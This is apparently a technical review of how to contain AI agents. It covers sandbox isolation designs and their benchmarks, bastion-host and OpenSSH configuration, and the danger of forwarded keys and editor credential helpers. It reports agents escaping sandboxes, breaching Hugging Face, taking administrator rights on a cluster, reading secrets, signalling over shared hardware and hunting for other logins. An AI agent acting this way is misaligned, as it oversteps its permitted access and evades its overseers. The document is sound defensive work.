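| Small file writes, each forced to disk | Direct disk access | Through the control VM | 35% fewer per second |
| Average time for a whole task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds | 7% longer |
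| The same, with the outside log | 85.7 seconds | 95.0 seconds | 11% longer |

The first row compares two ways of connecting separate VMs. The slower one passes each signal through the host, while Airlock's firmware delivers it directly. This comparison doesn't mean that Airlock is faster than having no isolation.

The loss in data rate hardly matters here, because even the slowest result, 4.1 gigabits per second, is faster than the board's 2.5-gigabit network port. An agent that mostly calls a model and downloads packages would seldom be slowed by it. Heavy database work would slow down more, because databases often force each write to disk.

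The whole-task figures come from 12 benchmark tasks, each run six times per configuration, and the agent spent more than 70% of the time waiting for the model. The 7% figure is approximate. On disk-heavy tasks the agent finished 4% sooner with Airlock, apparently because it took fewer steps in those runs. Time spent on the machine itself rose from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds, and this 33% increase is a better guide for jobs that do most of their work locally. The outside log added 259 milliseconds to each new encrypted connection.

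#### What Airlock leaves out

Airlock does not cover:

- physical attacks on the machine, or flaws in the processor and its firmware;
- denial of service, since the host can always stop running either VM;
- misuse of services that the policy permits;
- some covert channels, in which the agent signals to the host or to another program through timing or through its use of shared hardware;
- tampering with stored data, such as swapping the disk's contents for an older copy, unless the user adds separate disk protection.

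Misuse of permitted services matters most for the maintenance agent. Airlock would record a string of needless restarts but would not prevent them.

The design also trusts everything in the control VM, including a full Linux kernel and the code that reads the agent's requests. A flaw in that code could let the agent into the control VM. A team could not simply install Airlock today, because it is a prototype that runs only on Arm's design. Intel and AMD already sell processors with confidential VMs, but Abdollahi and colleagues leave support for them to future work.

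### Two designs that use ordinary hardware

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) presents open-source software that runs the agent in a Firecracker microVM and keeps the controls on the host. The microVM has no network card and can communicate only through a few channels that the host provides. On each channel, a separate host program called the signer approves or refuses each request and signs a record of the decision. If the signer is not running, nothing else starts.

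The agent has no network card, so it cannot look up names. The host does this instead, refuses any address on an internal network, and connects to the exact address it checked. This would have closed the gap in OpenAI's September incident. Ghosh also controls how finished work leaves. The agent's file changes come out as a proposed patch, and the signer approves or rejects every file before the host writes any of them.

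Unlike Airlock, Tracekit Box trusts the host. An agent that broke out of the microVM and took over the host would find the proxy, the signer and the real credentials there. The first version also runs Firecracker without the jailer, an extra layer that confines Firecracker in case an agent takes it over. Anyone who uses this version should put a firewall on another machine behind the host.

Ghosh built and tested the software but did not measure how well it withstands a capable attacker. All 13 end-to-end checks passed on a real machine in 28.5 seconds, including the time to download an image and start the microVM. He also fed malformed data to the code that reads the agent's input, where bugs are most dangerous, and fixed the nine faults this exposed. These tests show that the controls work as he intended.

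Companies that run many agents often use Kubernetes, a system that spreads containers across a group of machines. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, proposes an architecture for it with seven layers:

1. a separate identity for each agent;
2. rules on what that identity may change;
3. isolated places to run generated code;
4. network limits;
5. a gateway that checks every tool call;
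6. credentials kept away from the agent;
7. monitoring that can stop a program.

Its best idea is to enforce the same rule in two places. For example, the gateway and the Kubernetes API server, which carries out all changes to the system, both reject a request to shut down every copy of a service. If an agent stole a login and bypassed the gateway, the API server would still reject the request, because the agent has no control over that server.

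The architecture is only a proposal. Podala Narasimha reports no measured attack rates or running costs, and lists the experiments still needed. At least one sample policy also needs tightening before use. The network rule for agents permits DNS lookups of any name, which leaves a way out if the cluster's resolver forwards queries.

The paper's account of what the cloud companies provide is more immediately useful. Google's Kubernetes service offers managed gVisor sandboxes. Microsoft's offers Kata, which gives each small group of containers its own lightweight VM. On Amazon's service, customers must install and patch one of these themselves.

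### Machines that share hardware

In tests that OpenAI published in October 2026, agents in separate virtual machines communicated through their shared hardware when OpenAI asked them to. High-risk work should therefore run on a host reserved for one agent or one trusted group of agents, with no other customers' work or confidential data on the machine.

Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI helped the agents in these tests by giving them source code and configuration details and, in most cases, either pointing out the channel or supplying a way to use it. Most of the channels were slow. Such a channel also needs a cooperating party at the other end, which a single maintenance agent normally won't have. The better reason to keep that agent off a shared host is that if it broke out of its VM, whatever it was trying to reach would be on the same machine.

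OpenAI's situation is also unusual because models in development may not have finished their safety training, as the company points out in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It responds by using many layers of protection at once. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* lists restricted containers, lightweight virtual machines, identity controls, traffic filters and systems that stop a run when they detect danger. OpenAI has also added monitoring for communication between virtual machines, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*.

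### Is sandboxing enough?

After so many escapes, Green (2026) asks in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* whether sandboxes can contain capable agents at all. Green is a cryptographer who says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments, and he describes a discouraging record. Besides breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had administrator rights on one of its research clusters by 19 July and were reading cloud secrets. Anthropic and Google have also had incidents, and outside investigators keep finding more traces of agent activity on public websites. Green thinks the known cases may be "just the tip of the iceberg".

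This evidence supports an argument against relying on sandboxes. Every sandbox is software, all software has flaws, and some models can now find flaws faster than people can fix them. If thousands of copies of an agent search for weeks, they will probably find a flaw in their sandbox.

The usual reply, that these were bad sandboxes, is only partly right. The TechRadar article calls the escape a red herring and argues that the incident would have gone very differently in a properly configured sandbox. Its author runs Coder, a software vendor, so his claim calls for some caution, but Green's account partly supports him. When OpenAI rebuilt the mirror in July, it left a flaw in the machine's Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. But better configuration would not have removed the previously unknown flaws that the agents also used.

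Any single boundary may fail, but an agent facing two independent boundaries has to find a flaw in both, and its failed attempts on the second give people a chance to notice. OpenAI had weeks of such warnings before the Hugging Face breach. Layers also limit the harm from a successful escape. Anthropic divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, and a second boundary reduces both.

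This reply is convincing for most agents, but only if the boundaries are independent. The same flaw may defeat two filters that run on the same host or share an administrator password. The reply is less convincing for the most capable models, for which nobody has shown how many layers are enough. James Mickens, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), wants stronger sandboxes built from new hardware and software, and Airlock is a step in that direction.

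Even a perfect sandbox would leave misuse of permitted access to the credentials and start-up rules, so sandboxing is necessary but not enough.

### Choosing a placement

A workable rule is to assume the agent will break the nearest boundary and to put the important controls behind the next one. The strength of each boundary should depend on the agent's skill and on what it could reach by escaping.

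| The agent's work | Isolation | Where to put the network filter |
|---|---|---|
| Runs only code that people have reviewed, near nothing valuable | Container or gVisor | On the host |
| Runs code that nobody has reviewed, such as new packages | MicroVM | On separate hardware, with a second filter on the host if possible |
| Uses a model with strong hacking skills, or handles very sensitive data | MicroVM on a host that runs nothing else | On separate hardware, with a second filter on the host |

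The top row is a partial exception to the rule, since an agent that escaped from a container could change a filter on the host. This is acceptable only because the agent would gain little by doing so.

For a single agent, the office's existing firewall can serve as the separate hardware, provided that the agent's machine cannot log in to it. Special network cards with their own processors may eventually do the same job inside the server. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest moving Airlock's controls onto one, and NVIDIA is promoting a similar design. The Vanguard USA reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said complete disconnection would carry heavy overhead for AI data centres.

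The maintenance agent belongs in the middle row because it installs packages every night. The engineer can run it in a microVM on a spare machine and keep the volume caps and request log on that machine. The list of permitted destinations should be on both the spare machine and the office firewall. If the agent broke out of the microVM, it could remove the caps and delete the local log, but it still could not contact any machine outside the list, and the firewall would have its own record of the attempts.

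## Using a bastion host as the only way in

The network filter cannot inspect the requests that the maintenance agent makes over an SSH connection, so the bastion host and the two internal servers have to limit them. The default settings of OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, allow an agent to do far too much, but setting these limits takes only about twenty lines of configuration.

### From castle wall to jump host

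*Thinking About Firewalls*, by the early firewall designer Marcus Ranum, defines a bastion host as "a critical strong point in the network's security", a machine that gets extra attention, regular audits and sometimes modified software. Ranum took the name from the strongest parts of a castle's defences. Reference works often date this definition to 1990, but *A Toolkit and Methods for Internet Firewalls* (Ranum and Avolio, 1994) dates the paper to April 1993 and traces the term to another of Ranum's papers, from November 1992.

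Ranum's bastion stood between a company and the internet. If outsiders can reach every machine on a network, the administrator has to secure all of them, and in practice a few are always weak. With a bastion, outsiders can attack only one machine directly. Ranum concedes that an intruder who takes the bastion can go on to attack the whole network. He still thinks it worthwhile, because attackers have to come through a single machine, where someone may notice them.

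Later in the 1990s, companies began keeping servers in shared data centres, and administrators needed a controlled way to log in to them. The machine they logged in through became known as a jump host. Many people now use "jump host" and "bastion host" interchangeably.

When the client is an agent, the threat comes from the client itself, which is already inside the company's network. The bastion still helps in much the same way as before, by giving the team one place to check who is connecting, restrict where they can go and record the attempt. It also lets the engineer cut off every agent's access to the servers at once.

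### Two login paths, two bastions

A team that runs agents needs two login paths, which are easy to confuse:

```
  agent's sandbox -------> bastion 1 ----> internal servers A and B

  engineer's laptop -----> bastion 2 ----> machine that hosts the sandbox
```

On the upper path, the agent logs in and the bastion protects the servers from the agent. The engineer uses the lower path to read logs, install updates or stop a run, and there the bastion protects the agent's machine from outsiders.

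Using one bastion for both the agent and the engineer would save a machine, but it would give the agent a connection to the computer the engineer relies on to stop it. If the agent overloaded that computer, as OpenAI's agents overloaded their package mirror in July, the engineer might be unable to log in when she needed to. The second bastion should refuse all connections from the sandbox, and the first should have no route to the machine that hosts the sandbox. For the second path, a small team can often use the remote-access system its staff already have.

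### Building the first bastion

According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 10. Bastion Hosts*, the most exposed host also needs to be the most fortified. The engineer can build hers in this order:

1. **Install a minimal system.** She should leave out compilers, browsers and anything else the machine doesn't need. This leaves less to patch and fewer tools for an intruder.
2. **Turn off all other services.** Only SSH should accept connections. Ranum and Avolio ran four services on their bastion and kept the exposed code short. For example, they put a 700-line program in front of sendmail, a mail server with 20,000 lines of code.
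3. **Store no login keys.** If the bastion held a key to the servers, anyone who broke into it could log in to them too.
4. **Give each agent its own account.** The log will then show which agent connected, and she can shut out one without affecting the others.
5. **Accept only short-lived certificates.** An SSH certificate is a signed statement that a particular key may log in under certain account names until a certain time. If it expires after an hour, a key stolen from tonight's run is useless by morning. OpenSSH checks the expiry time only at login, so an open session continues.
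6. **Restrict the firewalls.** The servers should accept SSH connections only from the bastion. The bastion should be able to open connections only to the two servers, the log machine and an internal source of updates.
7. **Send the logs to another machine.** That machine should accept new entries from the bastion but give it no way to change old ones.

An article in Business Communications Review (1994) explains that an intruder who breaks into a firewall can erase the evidence if the log is stored there, and suggests sending the log to internal machines, printers or write-once disks. An intruder could still add false entries or stop the log, so the log machine should raise an alarm if the bastion stops sending entries.

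Nobody should need a shell, an open command session, on the bastion. Ranum points out that on a gateway without user logins, any login is a notable security event. The engineer can maintain the machine from its console, which also lets her back in if she makes a mistake in step 6.

### Logging in on the bastion, or passing through it

An older way to use a bastion is to open a session on it and start a second login from there. OpenSSH's ProxyJump option lets the client pass through instead:

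1. The client logs in to the bastion.
2. It asks the bastion to open a plain network connection to server A's SSH port.
3. The bastion checks the address against its list and opens the connection.
4. The client starts a second SSH login inside that connection. The encryption runs from the client to server A, so the bastion relays data it cannot read.
5. Server A checks the client's certificate for itself.

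| | Log in on the bastion, then onward | Pass through with ProxyJump |
|---|---|---|
| Where the second login starts | On the bastion | On the client |
| What the bastion needs for it | A key, or access to the user's key agent | Nothing |
| What the bastion can record | Every command and its output | Who connected, when and from where, and any refused destination |
| What an intruder on the bastion can do | Read and alter sessions, and use any keys within reach | Block connections, and see their timing and size |

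With ProxyJump, the bastion host cannot record the commands in a session. When a person is repairing a broken server, that record may be the only reliable account of what went wrong. It matters very little for the maintenance agent, because each server accepts only one command from the agent and can log every request.

ProxyJump is the better choice for agents. An agent with a session on the bastion could run programs on a machine that can reach the servers. To log in to a server from there, it would also need either a key stored on the bastion or key-agent forwarding, which lets the bastion send signing requests back to the user's keys. With ProxyJump the bastion needs neither, although something at the agent's end still has to hold the key.

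The end-to-end encryption works only if the client already knows each server's host key, which proves the server's identity. Otherwise, an intruder on the bastion could pose as server A and report a restart that never happened.

ProxyJump also does not protect the servers' own SSH software from the agent, because the bastion relays whatever the agent sends. Ranum and Avolio likewise warned that an attacker could still exploit a flaw in an internal server behind a general-purpose relay in their toolkit. The servers therefore need security updates as promptly as the bastion does.

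### The maintenance agent's settings

In this example, the agent's machine has the address 10.0.5.20, the bastion 10.0.7.5, and the servers 10.0.8.11 and 10.0.8.12. Engineers use an account called `ops` from the office network, 10.0.6.0/24. These are the bastion's settings:

```
PasswordAuthentication no
KbdInteractiveAuthentication no
AuthorizedKeysFile none
TrustedUserCAKeys /etc/ssh/user_ca.pub
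AllowUsers maint-agent@10.0.5.20 ops@10.0.6.0/24
MaxSessions 0
AllowTcpForwarding local
PermitOpen 10.0.8.11:22 10.0.8.12:22
AllowStreamLocalForwarding no
AllowAgentForwarding no
X11Forwarding no
```

The bastion relays connections only to the two destinations listed in `PermitOpen`. Without `PermitOpen`, OpenSSH permits every destination, according to *SSHD_CONFIG(5)*, its manual for these settings. The bastion would then relay the agent's traffic to anything the bastion itself could reach, much as OpenAI's package mirror did.

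`MaxSessions 0` stops anyone from opening a shell on the bastion but still allows relayed connections. `PermitOpen` depends on this shell restriction. OpenSSH (2006) warned that users could get around `PermitOpen` with a separate forwarding program such as netcat. They would need a shell on the bastion to run one there.

`PermitOpen` does not look up names, so the agent's SSH client must request each server exactly as it appears on the list. Numerical addresses are safer because attackers can forge the answers to name lookups, which is why Ranum and Avolio preferred them in their own rules.

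The third and fourth lines make certificates the only way to log in. The bastion ignores key files in users' folders, so an intruder can't keep access by adding a key there. By default, a certificate works only for the account names written in it. The agent's certificate lists `maint-agent` for the bastion and `restart-app` for the servers.

Each server has these settings:

```
PasswordAuthentication no
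KbdInteractiveAuthentication no
TrustedUserCAKeys /etc/ssh/user_ca.pub
AllowUsers restart-app@10.0.7.5 ops@10.0.7.5

Match User restart-app
    AuthorizedKeysFile none
    ForceCommand /usr/local/sbin/restart-app
    DisableForwarding yes
    PermitTTY no
```

`AllowUsers` repeats the firewall's rule that logins must come from the bastion, in case someone later loosens the firewall. `ForceCommand` makes the server run one program regardless of what the client requests. `DisableForwarding` stops the agent from using the server as another relay. Miller (2016), who added the option to OpenSSH, intended it to cover future kinds of forwarding as well as existing ones. `DisableForwarding` would be wrong for the bastion because it would block the forwarding that ProxyJump needs.

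The forced program is a short script:

```
#!/bin/sh
case "$SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND" in
  restart)
    exec sudo -n /usr/bin/systemctl restart app.service ;;
  *)
    logger -t restart-app -- "refused: $SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND"
    exit 1 ;;
esac
```

OpenSSH puts the client's request in `SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND`. The script compares it with the word `restart` and never runs the request itself. A shorter script could ignore the request and always restart the service, but then an agent that tried to list files would cause a restart.

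The script uses `sudo`, which lets an account run particular commands with administrator rights. The engineer should allow `restart-app` to run only this exact command with `sudo`, and make sure the account cannot edit the script. The account also needs an ordinary login shell, because OpenSSH uses that shell to start the forced program.

The agent's SSH configuration file names the bastion as the ProxyJump host, and the agent runs `ssh server-a restart`. The file is only a convenience, because the agent can override anything in it with command-line options, which take priority according to OpenSSH's *SSH_CONFIG(5)*.

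The file does help if the harness runs SSH outside the sandbox, where a malicious host name could inject a shell command. Help Net Security's *OpenSSH 10.3 patches five security bugs and drops legacy rekeying support* (2026) reports that version 10.3 checks the user and host names given to ProxyJump on the command line, but not those in configuration files. The safest approach is to keep fixed names in a file the agent cannot edit, and never to build the command from text the model wrote.

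### When the agent asks for anything else

| The agent's request | Result | Setting responsible |
|---|---|---|
| `restart` on server A | The service restarts | |
| A shell on the bastion | Refused | `MaxSessions 0` |
| A connection through the bastion to the production database | Refused, with a log entry | `PermitOpen` |
| A connection to a different port on server A | Refused, with a log entry | `PermitOpen` |
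| `cat /etc/passwd` on server A | The script logs the request and exits | `ForceCommand` |
| A file copy to or from server A | The script logs the request and exits | `ForceCommand` |
| A connection onward from server A | Refused | `DisableForwarding` |
| `restart`, forty times | Forty restarts | None |

The last row needs a few more lines in the script to store the time of the previous restart and block another within twelve hours. The agent can't change this limit because the script is on the server. Engineers can still restart the service at any time through their own account.

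The settings in force may differ from those in the main file. OpenSSH generally uses the first value it finds for each setting, and Debian's version reads a folder of extra files before the rest of that file, so a forgotten file in the folder can override a rule in the main one. Debian's version also accepts some environment variables from the client. According to OpenSSH's documentation, certain variables can help users escape a restricted account, so the engineer should remove the line that accepts them.

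To see what would apply to the agent, she can run this on the bastion:

```
sshd -G -C user=maint-agent,host=agent.internal.example,addr=10.0.5.20
```

If she saves the output to compare with next month's, the comparison should ignore capitalization, because OpenSSH's *release 10.4* (2026) changed how this command prints setting names. She should then try every row of the table from inside the sandbox, because a refused connection is better evidence than a printed setting.

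### How bastions fail

| Failure | First sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A second route to the servers | A server records a login that the bastion does not | Close the route, then test from several other machines |
| A shared account | One account logs in from two machines, or nobody can say who used it | Create an account for each agent and withdraw the shared certificate |
| An unpatched bastion | The installed package lacks a fix that its supplier has announced | Install the fix, then turn on automatic security updates |
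| Logs that nobody reads | A deliberate false alarm gets no response | Have a program check the log every morning |

**Second routes** are an old problem. Ranum warned that one enterprising employee with a dial-up modem could compromise the security of an entire network. Today the second route might be a remote-support program or a cloud provider's web console. People usually add these for good reasons, often during an emergency, and then forget about them, so the engineer should repeat the test after every major change to the network.

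**Shared accounts** make the log much less useful, and they can let agents exchange files, as happened on OpenAI's package mirror. Separate accounts prevent file exchange only if each has its own permissions and storage.

**Patching** has become more urgent. OpenSSH's *release 10.5* (2026) describes a recent flood of security reports, many from AI models or people using them. In several cases, a second researcher independently found a bug that an AI tool had already found, which suggests that attackers can find them too. Version 10.5 came out on 11 August and was the third release in just over four months, after *release 10.3* (2026) on 2 April and version 10.4 on 6 July.

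The version number alone does not show whether a bastion is up to date, because suppliers often add fixes to older versions. For example, the change log from Oracle (2026) lists security fixes from July 2026 in a package still numbered 9.9p1. The engineer should compare the full package number with her supplier's security notices.

**Unread logs** are the easiest failure to prevent here, because the agent's work is regular. Restarting the service on two servers takes two logins to the bastion and one to each server, so an ordinary night produces four login entries. A small program can count them and send a message if the total isn't four or if any request was refused. Ranum and Avolio had a similar system in 1994 that could page the system manager when a log entry matched a chosen pattern.

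A message is useful only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff failed to act on their June alert. For an unimportant job like a nightly restart, the program can suspend the agent's account on the bastion until an engineer has looked at the log. At worst, a false alarm leaves the service running for a day without its updates.

### Alternatives

An **identity-aware proxy** checks the user's identity, and often the state of the user's device, before it allows a connection to an internal service. It suits companies with many staff and many internal websites, because one set of rules can cover them all. An agent running at night can't rely on checks designed for people, such as a prompt on a phone, so the agent needs a separate machine identity. The agent can also reach other systems through the proxy, so the proxy needs the same narrow list of permitted addresses as a bastion.

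With a **cloud session service**, a small program on each server connects out to the cloud provider, and users reach the server through the provider. The servers then need no open login port, and the team has no bastion to patch. But each server needs an outbound connection, and anyone who can change the team's cloud permissions can grant access to the servers. The service can record sessions it handles itself, but if it only relays an SSH connection, it cannot read the contents, just as a bastion cannot with ProxyJump.

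A **narrow API** replaces the agent's remote logins. Each server runs a small web service that accepts one request, such as POST `/restart`, and offers no shell. The network filter can then check the method and path, which it cannot do with SSH. Ranum and Avolio would probably have approved, since they called firewalls a "stop-gap measure" and thought the lasting answer was strong authentication and well-designed protocols in the applications. But the team has to write and maintain the service, and a mistake in its authentication code could let anyone on the network restart the application.

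For one agent and two servers, the bastion is the best of these options. The forced command works like an API with a single request, and it relies on software that many people examine. A real API is worth building when several agents need the same action, or when requests carry details, such as a version number, that the server has to check.

If the service restarts every night regardless of what the agent does, a simpler option is for a timer on each server to restart it. The agent then needs no login to either server.

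## Why forwarded logins are dangerous for agents

The bastion host and the two internal servers grant permissions based on whose key was used to log in. The maintenance agent's certificate lets it restart one service. The engineer's certificate allows a full command session on both servers, and the agent may be able to use that certificate without having a copy of it.

The usual cause is key-agent forwarding, which lets an engineer log in to one machine and still use her keys from there. Some code editors pass other logins along in a similar way. These features are much better suited to people, who disconnect when they finish work, than to agents that keep running.

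### How a key agent signs

A private login key normally sits on disk in encrypted form, and its owner types a passphrase to unlock it. The key agent, a small program called `ssh-agent`, saves her from typing the passphrase at every login:

1. The engineer adds her key with the command `ssh-add` and types the passphrase once. The key agent keeps the unlocked key in memory.
2. Other programs contact the key agent through a socket, a special file for exchanging messages. A variable called `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` holds the socket's path, and programs that she starts from the same session inherit it.
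3. When she logs in to a server, her SSH client asks the key agent which keys it has.
4. The client sends the key agent a challenge to sign. It contains an identifier for this connection, the account name and the rest of the login request.
5. The key agent signs the challenge and returns only the signature.
6. The server checks the signature against the public half of her key and lets her in.

*Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol* (Miller, 2026) defines the requests that a program can make to an SSH agent, such as listing keys, adding or removing them, and asking for a signature. None of these requests returns a private key. A signature made for one login can't be reused for another, because it covers a session identifier that differs for every connection.

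Programs send requests to ssh-agent through a socket. OpenBSD's manual for it, *SSH-AGENT(1)*, warns that only the current user can open this socket but that it is "easily abused by root" (the administrator account) "or another instance of the same user".

### What forwarding adds

If the engineer turns on forwarding, the SSH server on the remote machine creates a second socket there. A program on that machine can send a challenge to the socket, and the challenge travels back through her connection to the key agent on her laptop:

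```
  remote machine                          engineer's laptop

  any program under   --- challenge --->
  her account, or                         key agent
  root                <-- signature ----  (holds her keys)
```

Her keys never leave the laptop, but while she is connected, programs on the remote machine can use them to log in as her wherever those keys work. They lose this access when she disconnects, but any session a program has already opened continues, and the program may have left its own login key on the server.

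Suppose the engineer connects to the maintenance agent's sandbox to fix a fault, with forwarding on. The network filter lets the agent contact the bastion, which relays it to server A. Server A accepts logins to the engineers' `ops` account from the bastion's address, because engineers also connect through the bastion. The agent could use a signature from her laptop to log in as `ops` and run anything that account allows, even though every control was working as she had configured it. She can prevent this by moving the engineers' logins to the second bastion, which refuses connections from the sandbox, and removing `ops@10.0.7.5` from the servers' settings.

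### Why agents make this worse

Miller's *SSH agent restriction* describes the typical attack, in which a user forwards her key agent to a machine that an intruder already controls. If she forwards it to a machine running an AI agent, that AI agent could misuse her keys without any intruder.

The SSH client automatically uses whatever keys the key agent offers, so an AI agent that runs an ordinary Git command over SSH may get the engineer's access without looking for it. If a command fails, the AI agent may start searching for other logins, as one in Anthropic's log did.

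Agents also run much longer than most people's sessions. Each forwarded connection normally gets a new socket, so a program that started during an earlier connection still has the path to the old one. Some people who keep terminal sessions running for days install a script that updates the path. On a shared account, the same script would restore the agent's access whenever its owner reconnected.

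An agent on the engineer's own laptop can use her keys without forwarding. Starting it as a background service may not prevent this. A configuration that Debian developers discuss on a mailing list (Debian, 2025) sets `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` for the user's whole service manager, so background services can inherit it as well as programs started from a terminal.

Many sandboxes share the temporary folder `/tmp` with the rest of the machine, and OpenSSH used to put its sockets there. OpenSSH's *release 10.1* (2025) moved them to `~/.ssh/agent`, so that a program with access to `/tmp` would not automatically be able to use the keys. This does not help if the sandbox also has access to the home folder. The Debian configuration puts its socket in the user's runtime folder, so the engineer has to look for sockets across the whole system.

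### The Huang case

Switching off key-agent forwarding is not always enough. In *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials*, Huang (2026) describes running the agent OpenClaw around the clock on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. He gave it a GitHub token for a single repository. He worked on the same machine over SSH in the VS Code editor, with forwarding off in his SSH settings.

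In a test in February 2026, Huang started a terminal session through VS Code, left it running and disconnected the editor. He then asked the agent to clone an unrelated private repository from that session. The attempt failed, as he expected. Later he reconnected VS Code to work on something else and repeated the request. This time the agent cloned the repository and listed its files, although nobody had changed a setting or given it a new login.

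The cause was a credential helper, a program that supplies Git with logins so people don't have to type them. While VS Code is connected, its server on the remote machine offers a helper through a socket, and any program running under the same account can use it. Huang checked the editor's log and found `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` empty, which ruled out key-agent forwarding. He attributes the helper to his GitHub Copilot login but reports no test with Copilot signed out, so signing out may not fully fix the problem.

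This is one developer's demonstration, and the agent tried the private repository only because he asked it to. It still shows why a narrow token doesn't guarantee narrow access. The agent could use everything available to its account at that moment, not just the token.

Huang suggests several remedies, including signing out of Copilot and being careful about when to connect. His best suggestion is to run the agent on a separate machine, because then no one has to remember to take precautions. A separate account on the same machine should also work, as long as the agent cannot become root. The maintenance agent's network filter would have blocked this clone, since GitHub is not on its allowlist.

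### Two older failures

In 2019 an intruder used a forwarded key agent to get into the production systems of Matrix.org, which runs a large server for the Matrix chat network. According to Matrix.org's notice, *We have discovered and addressed a security breach* (2019), the intruder broke into a build server, which compiles and tests software, on 13 March, but did not reach production until 4 April, when someone logged in to a build machine with forwarding on.

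The rule of thumb to forward keys only to trusted machines failed at Matrix.org. Several staff members trusted Matrix.org's own servers, so they had set their computers to forward keys to all of them. The first sign of trouble was an outside researcher's warning on 9 April that the build software was vulnerable. Staff then found an unfamiliar login key on 19 machines. They took the service offline on 11 April, rebuilt the production systems, and turned off forwarding on the servers.

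Like that build server, an agent's machine runs code that nobody has read, and people log in to it when something breaks.

The other case put the user's own computer at risk. Abbasi (2023), in *CVE-2023-38408*, announced that researchers at the security company Qualys had found a way to run commands through a forwarded key agent. The key agent can load extra libraries to work with smart cards and similar hardware, and it accepted remote machines' requests to load them. An attacker who controlled the remote machine could run code on the user's computer if certain libraries were installed there. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2023-051* (2023) lists versions 5.5 to 9.3p1 as affected.

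OpenSSH fixed the flaw in version 9.3p2 on 19 July 2023. According to the release announcement (quoted in Obenour, 2023, *Re: Announce: OpenSSH 9.3p2 released*), the key agent now refuses remote requests to load these libraries unless the user allows them. Users who could not update could start the key agent with an empty list of permitted libraries, using `ssh-agent -P ''`.

The repair relies on the SSH client to tell the key agent which requests are remote, and other forwarding tools may not do so. OpenSSH's own check also had a flaw, which was fixed in version 10.5 in August 2026. When a user had locked her key agent with a passphrase, it refused the messages that identify remote connections, so remote programs could do things meant only for local ones, including adding hardware tokens.

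### Defences, strongest first

| Defence | What it prevents | With nobody present |
|---|---|---|
| A separate account for the agent | Use of people's sockets and helpers, unless the agent becomes root | Works |
| No forwarding | Use of keys on people's own machines | Works |
| ProxyJump instead | The usual need for forwarding | Works |
| Keys limited to named destinations | Logins anywhere else | Works |
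| Confirmation or a hardware touch for each use | Logins that the owner refuses | The agent's own logins fail |
| A time limit on the key | Logins after it expires | Works once the time is up |

**A separate account** is the only defence in the table that covers editor helpers as well as login keys. No person should use the account, even for debugging. To investigate a fault, the engineer can read the logs from the host or start a copy of the sandbox with no agent running.

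Key-agent forwarding is off by default in the OpenSSH client, but one line in a configuration file can turn it on for hundreds of machines. The engineer should therefore also block it on the agent's machine with `AllowAgentForwarding no`. The internal servers need this line too, because they currently rely on `DisableForwarding`. That setting is meant to block key-agent forwarding, but according to the notes for OpenSSH's *release 10.0*, it failed to in earlier versions.

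ProxyJump, which the bastion already uses, removes the usual reason for forwarding.

**Destination limits** arrived in OpenSSH 8.9. They restrict where a key can log in and which machines it may pass through. The engineer could load her key like this:

```
ssh-add -t 4h -h ops@10.0.7.5 -h ops@10.0.8.11 \
        -h ops@10.0.8.12 ~/.ssh/id_ed25519
```

Each `-h` entry permits a login from her laptop to one account on one machine. If she forwards her key agent to the AI agent's sandbox by mistake, programs there can't use the key, because no entry allows a path through the sandbox. She would have to add an entry such as `first-machine>second-machine` to permit such a path.

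Miller explains that the key agent enforces this by checking the server's host key before signing a login. The server signs the connection's identifier with its host key, and the client passes that signature to the key agent. The key agent verifies the signature and checks that the host key is on the permitted list. For a forwarded request, the login data must also contain the destination's host key, so a malicious machine cannot obtain a signature for one server and use it on another.

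OpenBSD's *ssh-add.1* manual notes that keys have no destination limits by default and that using a restricted key through a forwarded login requires support in both the remote client and the server. The laptop must already have the host key for every host on the list, and a restricted key cannot sign Git commits. The laptop should also have the fix from version 10.5, because the locking flaw let remote programs use restricted keys.

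Bernat, in *Safer SSH agent forwarding*, calls this protection "quite limited" and still advises against forwarding. He is right about any machine on a permitted path, since an intruder there can use the key for every destination allowed through it. Miller makes a similar point and says that only the final destination can't be forged. But when the list allows no path through the agent's machine, the limits protect well against accidental forwarding.

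**Confirmation** means the key agent prompts its owner before each signature. Some hardware keys require a touch instead. Bernat suggests starting a separate key agent for one connection, loading only the key that connection needs, and requiring confirmation for each use. This is reasonable for a person who can't avoid forwarding.

If every login must be confirmed, an agent's overnight job fails because nobody is awake to approve its logins, and sooner or later somebody will probably switch the prompt off. The engineer's keys are safe while she is asleep, because nobody approves requests to use them. During the day, when she is making several logins herself, she may also approve a request that isn't hers. Miller pointed out in 2022 that the prompt did not say which server the request was for.

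A **time limit** is the weakest defence, because an agent needs only seconds to log in. It is still worth setting, since the key agent otherwise keeps a key for as long as it runs. The limit should end with the engineer's working day. An eight-hour limit that starts at five in the afternoon leaves the key available until one in the morning. Certificates need less attention, because `ssh-add` 10.1 and later sets them to be deleted from the key agent five minutes after they expire.

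### The case for giving agents a key agent

Some engineers recommend the key agent as a safe way to let AI agents log in. *Giving coding agents ssh access without disclosing secrets*, an article on Patrick McCanna's website, calls this "delegation without disclosure". The AI agent can log in, but it cannot paste the key into a chat, send it to the model's provider or save it for later. The owner can withdraw access by stopping the key agent, without replacing the key on every server.

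Forwarding a login is safer than giving an AI agent the key file. A stolen key works from anywhere until someone notices and replaces it, whereas a forwarded socket works only while the key agent is running and reachable. Forwarding also stops the AI agent from uploading the key, which the volume caps could not do.

But an AI agent can do plenty of damage without the key itself. It needs only one successful login to delete a production database. The key agent checks that it holds the requested key and that no restriction blocks its use, but not what the AI agent will do after the login. McCanna's article describes the access as limited to signing, which is true of the socket, but that limit doesn't restrict what the AI agent can do on the servers it logs in to.

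Stopping the key agent prevents new signatures, but open sessions continue and any changes the AI agent has made remain, so the promise that this ends all access "instantly" is also too strong. Sharing the engineer's key and account also makes the servers' logs less useful, as any shared account does.

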